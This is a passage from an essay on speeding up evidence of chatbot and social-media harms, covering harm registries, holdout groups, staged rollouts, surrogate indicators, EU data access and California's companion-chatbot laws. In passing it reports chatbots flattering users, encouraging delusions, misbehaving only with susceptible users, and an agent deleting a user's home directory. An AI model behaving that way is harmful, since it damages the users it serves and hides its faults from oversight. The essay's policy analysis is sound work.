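The comparison with feeds holds for harms that build up gradually through changes in habits, beliefs or skills. Someone might stop asking friends for advice, become more certain that they are right in every quarrel or lose the ability to solve equations unaided. If a chatbot correctly solves a pupil's algebra problems every evening for a year, none of the transcripts will contain an error. To detect any harm, researchers would have to compare the pupil with similar pupils who did their own algebra.

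Plane crashes and software outages are better precedents than social media for sudden failures of language models. When an agent deletes a user's home directory or a chatbot starts calling its users divine, people notice quickly and usually know what caused the problem. The main danger is that a single failure could do more damage than anyone can repair, and getting evidence faster afterwards would not prevent that.

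Some harms have features of both. If a chatbot encourages a delusion, the damage may build up over weeks, but a psychiatrist could probably recognize the problem from one conversation. The company first has to find that conversation among those of a billion users, which is harder if the chatbot misbehaves only with susceptible users, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did. Most of the delay in such cases comes from the search, and a company can speed that up without waiting years for a comparison group.

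## Ways to get evidence of harm sooner

Amy Orben, who is leading the Bradford trial, and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University think slow evidence benefits the companies that could do the most to speed it up. Their 2025 *Science* paper, *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, describes the problem and proposes several remedies.

### A cycle that rewards not knowing

Orben and Matias describe a cycle in which a company releases a product to millions of people and spends little on studying its safety. This leaves the work to researchers at universities and charities, who have far less money and can't get the data. Their causal evidence comes late or not at all, and without it governments struggle to justify new rules. The company then has no more reason to fund safety research on its next product than it had for the last one. According to the University of Cambridge, they also say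 that some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research until they see certain kinds of causal evidence, while declining to fund the studies that would produce that evidence.

The plaintiffs' account of Project Mercury fits this description well. But the last step, in which governments fail to act, has become less likely since the paper came out. Australia imposed its age limit without proof that the limit would help. In September 2026, California's governor signed a law that bars certain platforms from offering under-16s an "addictive feature" such as autoplay or a feed of recommended content, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A shortage of evidence can therefore lead governments either to adopt untested rules or to adopt none.

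### Registries of suspected harm

Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harms from technology, much as they already report polluted rivers. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes how one might work. Staff would log severe incidents before anyone had confirmed the cause, and each suspected harm would move up, down or off the list as evidence arrived. Researchers could use the list to choose what to study and to justify their choice when applying for funding.

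A registry mainly helps people notice a harm sooner. It does less to identify the cause, because it includes only people who already suspect one. Orben and Matias also propose adding information about technology to existing records, such as those on deaths, which could help more. Suppose coroners recorded chatbot use for every suicide and found that 40% of the people who died had asked a chatbot for emotional advice, compared with 20% of living people of the same age and sex. The odds of having done so would be 2.7 times as high among those who died. Unhappy people seek more advice, so this wouldn't prove that chatbots caused any deaths, but it would give researchers a reason to investigate. The records would also cover deaths that families had never thought of blaming on a chatbot.

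### Acting on less evidence

Researchers usually establish a harm before testing remedies. Orben and Matias propose doing both at once. Testing of a remedy would start once the evidence reached a "minimum viable evidence" threshold, which panels of experts, affected people or other members of the public could set. The threshold would be lower for a company that obstructs independent research and hides its own safety tests.

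At present, a company that suspects its product is harmful may delay action by withholding data. Under the proposal's lower threshold, withholding data would bring the tests forward. But the panels would need to distinguish obstruction from other reasons for refusing, since a small company may be unable to pay for research and a chatbot company may be protecting its users' privacy.

The main objection to acting on weaker evidence is that people will act wrongly more often. Suppose people suspect 100 product features, of which 30 are harmful. A harmful feature does society 10 units of harm for each year it stays, and removing any feature deprives people of 2 units of benefit a year. A strong study takes five years, identifies 80% of the harmful features and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Weaker evidence arrives after one year, identifies 70% and wrongly flags 30%. The table gives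 the total loss over ten years for this case and for one in which only 10 of the 100 features are harmful.

| Policy | Cost if 30 are harmful | Cost if 10 are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five years for the strong study | 2,110 | 770 |
| Act after one year and never revisit | 1,866 | 982 |
| Act after one year, then follow the strong study | 1,606 | 762 |

With 30 harmful features, acting early gives a better overall result than waiting, even though it removes 21 harmless features instead of 7. With 10 harmful features, acting early gives a worse result, because most of the features it removes are harmless. Revisiting the decision after five years gives the best result in both cases, but only by a small margin in the second.

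That third policy works only if someone finishes the strong study after the feature is removed and the government is willing to reverse its decision. South Korea, for example, kept its night-time gaming curfew for ten years. This is less of a problem if the early step is a test, as Orben and Matias intend, rather than a ban. A company could remove the feature for a random half of its users, or a random 1%, and compare them with the rest. A mistaken removal would then do much less harm, and the test would provide the stronger evidence.

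The panels might also disagree, as did the expert reports on teenagers and social media compared in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026). A panel that chose its studies loosely could set almost any threshold, so it would need fixed rules for finding and weighing studies.

### Leaving some users on the old version

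A company can keep a randomly chosen holdout group on an older version for a year or more, which helps identify the cause of a delayed harm. Facebook did something similar in its year-long test of extra notifications.

A holdout of this kind could be tiny. To detect an effect of 0.03 SD, a company needs survey answers from about 17,400 people in each group. If one in ten people replied, it would have to invite about 350,000 in total, or 0.035% of a billion users. Nobody has to give up a product they have used for years, so the comparison avoids the hysteresis that weakens the deactivation trials. It would still miss any harm that the old and new versions share, and any effect that spreads between users.

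An older version of a chatbot may also be more dangerous. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, greatly improved the model's test results for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. Few people would defend leaving a random group on the earlier model for a year. A company could instead give everyone the safety fixes and withhold optional features, such as memory of past chats or a warmer tone, from the random group.

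Academic researchers may have little reason to follow users of an old model. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026), which describes which kinds of papers are likely to be worth publishing, treats research on AI models no longer in use as generally of historical interest. This is sensible for a paper about one model's mistakes, but less so for one about memory or flattery, which later models may share. No chatbot company appears to have published results from a long-running holdout that measured users' well-being.

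### Releasing in stages

If a company releases a feature in some places before others, researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't. Facebook's gradual spread across US colleges allowed this comparison by accident. Companies still release features in stages, but the stages are short and mostly meant to catch technical faults. OpenAI's sycophantic update, for example, reached all its users within two days. OpenAI has introduced advertising in ChatGPT more slowly, in one group of countries after another, so outsiders could compare users in countries with and without ads.

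Bak-Coleman and colleagues list feature rollouts as a useful source of comparison but warn that they can mislead when the order isn't random. If a company starts with its richest markets, for example, the comparison would mix the feature's effect with everything else that is changing in rich countries. Choosing the order at random would fix this with almost no extra effort. Releasing to whole regions also exposes most of a user's friends at once, so the comparison includes much of the spillover that experiments on individuals miss.

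The number of regions limits what such a comparison can detect, however many people live in them. If average well-being in each region drifts by 0.05 SD for unrelated reasons, a comparison of 20 early regions with 20 late ones can reliably detect only effects of about 0.044 SD or larger.

The gap between stages also affects how large the difference between regions is and how long it lasts. If a harm grows by 0.02 SD with each year of use, regions that got the feature a year early stay 0.02 SD worse off than the late regions for as long as the harm keeps growing. But if the harm reaches its full size within weeks, the difference disappears soon after the late regions get the feature, so researchers have to measure it before then.

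### Asking again, and predicting from early signs

The cheapest way to notice a delayed harm is to ask people later. A company could pick a random sample of users who asked for advice, get their consent, and ask them six weeks later what they did and whether they would do it again. Academics have surveyed users weeks or months later in trials, including the six-month study by Stray and colleagues, but chatbot companies still collect most ratings within minutes.

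People who regret following the advice may be less willing to answer. If 10% of users regret it and they reply half as often as the others, the survey will show about 5%. This error matters less when the company compares two versions of a model, if it affects both equally. No follow-up survey will find a harm that users don't recognise, such as a false belief they still hold.

Researchers can also look for an early indicator that predicts the later outcome. In the simplest version,

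predicted later effect = b × effect on the indicator

where b is how much the later outcome usually changes when the indicator changes by one unit. If a feature lowers mood after two weeks by 0.10 SD and b is 0.3, researchers would expect a later effect of 0.03 SD. A team of economists including Susan Athey and Raj Chetty tested a method of this kind on a job-training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

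The formula works only if the feature affects the later outcome entirely through the indicator. This condition failed in the 1980s, when doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after heart attacks because those heartbeats predict sudden death. A randomized trial later found that patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients taking a placebo. Similarly, if the indicator is a pupil's mood, a chatbot that does their homework could improve it while weakening their algebra.

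A good indicator could cut the time it takes to notice a harm, and to identify its cause, from years to weeks. But researchers can learn which indicators to trust only from experiments that ran long enough to measure the later outcome, so companies need to run some long holdouts first.

### Access to company data in Europe

Most of these tools depend on the company's cooperation. Article 40 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that could help them identify causes. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request publicly available data directly from the company. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which orders the company to provide the data if it approves the project. Under the detailed rules, researchers may request A/B test results, so an approved researcher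 might eventually see results from a holdout that the company would never have published.

Progress has been slow. The rules for internal data took effect only on 29 October 2025, three years after the law passed. A researcher who obtained data that day and followed users for one year would probably not have reported results by late 2026. Companies have also resisted the simpler route of giving researchers public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this data too hard to get. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access.

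The law is hard to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot is not obviously a platform or a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But treating ChatGPT as a search engine might give researchers data only about searches, and not about other conversations, such as one about a user's marriage. Researchers should be able to get data more easily on chatbots built into platforms that the law already covers, such as Grok on X.

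Researchers need funding as well as access to data. Matias and his co-author Penney argue that courts should use money from rulings and settlements to fund research independent of the industry, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bridging the Gap Between Litigation and Science*. One per cent of Meta's $17 billion settlement with the states, for example, would be $170 million. *Social media harm abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes public health assessments of platforms as a remedy in lawsuits against them.

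### What California's chatbot laws will collect

California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling users' suicidal thoughts. A state office will publish the data.

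The first report will cover 2026, so a referral made that January won't be counted publicly until at least 18 months later. The count will also be hard to interpret. If one company reports 100,000 referrals and another 20,000, the first may have more users, more distressed users or a more sensitive detector. A company that improves its detector will appear to have a growing problem. The law limits the report to these items, so it won't include the number of users or what happened to them.

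Lawmakers had considered collecting more evidence. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version of the bill that required companies to undergo regular outside audits and to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, whether the user or the chatbot raised them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) reports that the legislature removed the audits before passing the bill. It also notes that the law requires companies to use "evidence-based" methods to measure suicidal thoughts but doesn't define the term, so two companies may count differently. A drawback of counting more carefully is that companies might have to analyse and keep more of their users' most private conversations.

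The second law, Adam's Law, was signed in September 2026 and is named after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text, which keeps the reporting duty and adds protections for users under 18. From July 2027, companies that let children use their companion chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed one. They must also give the public a way to report incidents. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Such records made a cause plausible in Wan's case, though she was 31 and the law would not have covered her.

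California's attorney general must open a separate public reporting system by January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Independent audits start by January 2029. These measures should help people notice acute harms sooner, but they are untested, and researchers may see little of the results. A version of the law described in an analysis for the California Legislature would have given qualified researchers anonymised audit data, but the official summary of the final law mentions no such access.

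Adam's Law covers psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. A company could therefore comply without looking for a shift of 0.05 SD in every child's mood. It may also struggle to foresee many harms before release. Matias and Wright (2022) concluded in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* that nobody can yet reliably predict how adaptive algorithms and human behaviour will affect each other.

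The law may produce better evidence by accident. It limits children to two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots unless a parent changes the setting, and it turns off the chatbots' memory of earlier conversations by default. If companies apply these settings only in California, researchers can compare children there with children in other states. They would need to start surveying both groups before July 2027.

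### Slowing down releases

Companies could also wait for the evidence before releasing the next product. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

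These steps mainly suit dangers that an expert can find by testing a model. None of them involves following users for years, and a pause in developing new models would still leave a billion people using the existing ones. The evaluators could help with slow harms if companies also gave them the results of holdouts and follow-up surveys.

Revising a product less often does little for correction unless the evidence also arrives sooner. In the earlier model of corrections that overshoot, a company that revises its product every six months on five-year-old evidence can safely correct at most 15% of the measured error per revision, or about 30% a year. If it revises once a year instead, the limit is 28% a year. If it keeps the six-month schedule but gets its evidence within a year, the limit rises to 62% per revision. The yearly schedule does reduce the number of untested versions people use from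 ten to five.

When a product helps people, waiting also delays that help. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 39 trials in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety by about 0.3 SD. If one user in ten gained that much from a new chatbot and the rest gained nothing, the average gain across all users would be 0.03 SD, about as large as some of the harms in the feed experiments. People who can't get a therapist may lose the most from a delay.

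Gloria Mark, in *The billion-person experiment*, suggests borrowing from the regulation of medicines and medical devices. An oversight body would decide which technologies need long-term evaluation and could order changes even years after release. People could use a product while it was being studied, but they would be exposed to any harm until the study ended.

A cap on the number of users would limit both downsides. About 157,000 people in each group are enough to detect an average effect of 0.01 SD, so a company that gave a new companion feature to a million people for a year could learn almost as much about the feature's average effect as one that gave it to a billion. But researchers could easily miss rare harms. If a feature seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a million users would include only about ten cases. If only one company accepted a cap, it might also lose users to competitors,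 so caps would probably need the kind of industry agreement that Amodei wants for the most capable models.
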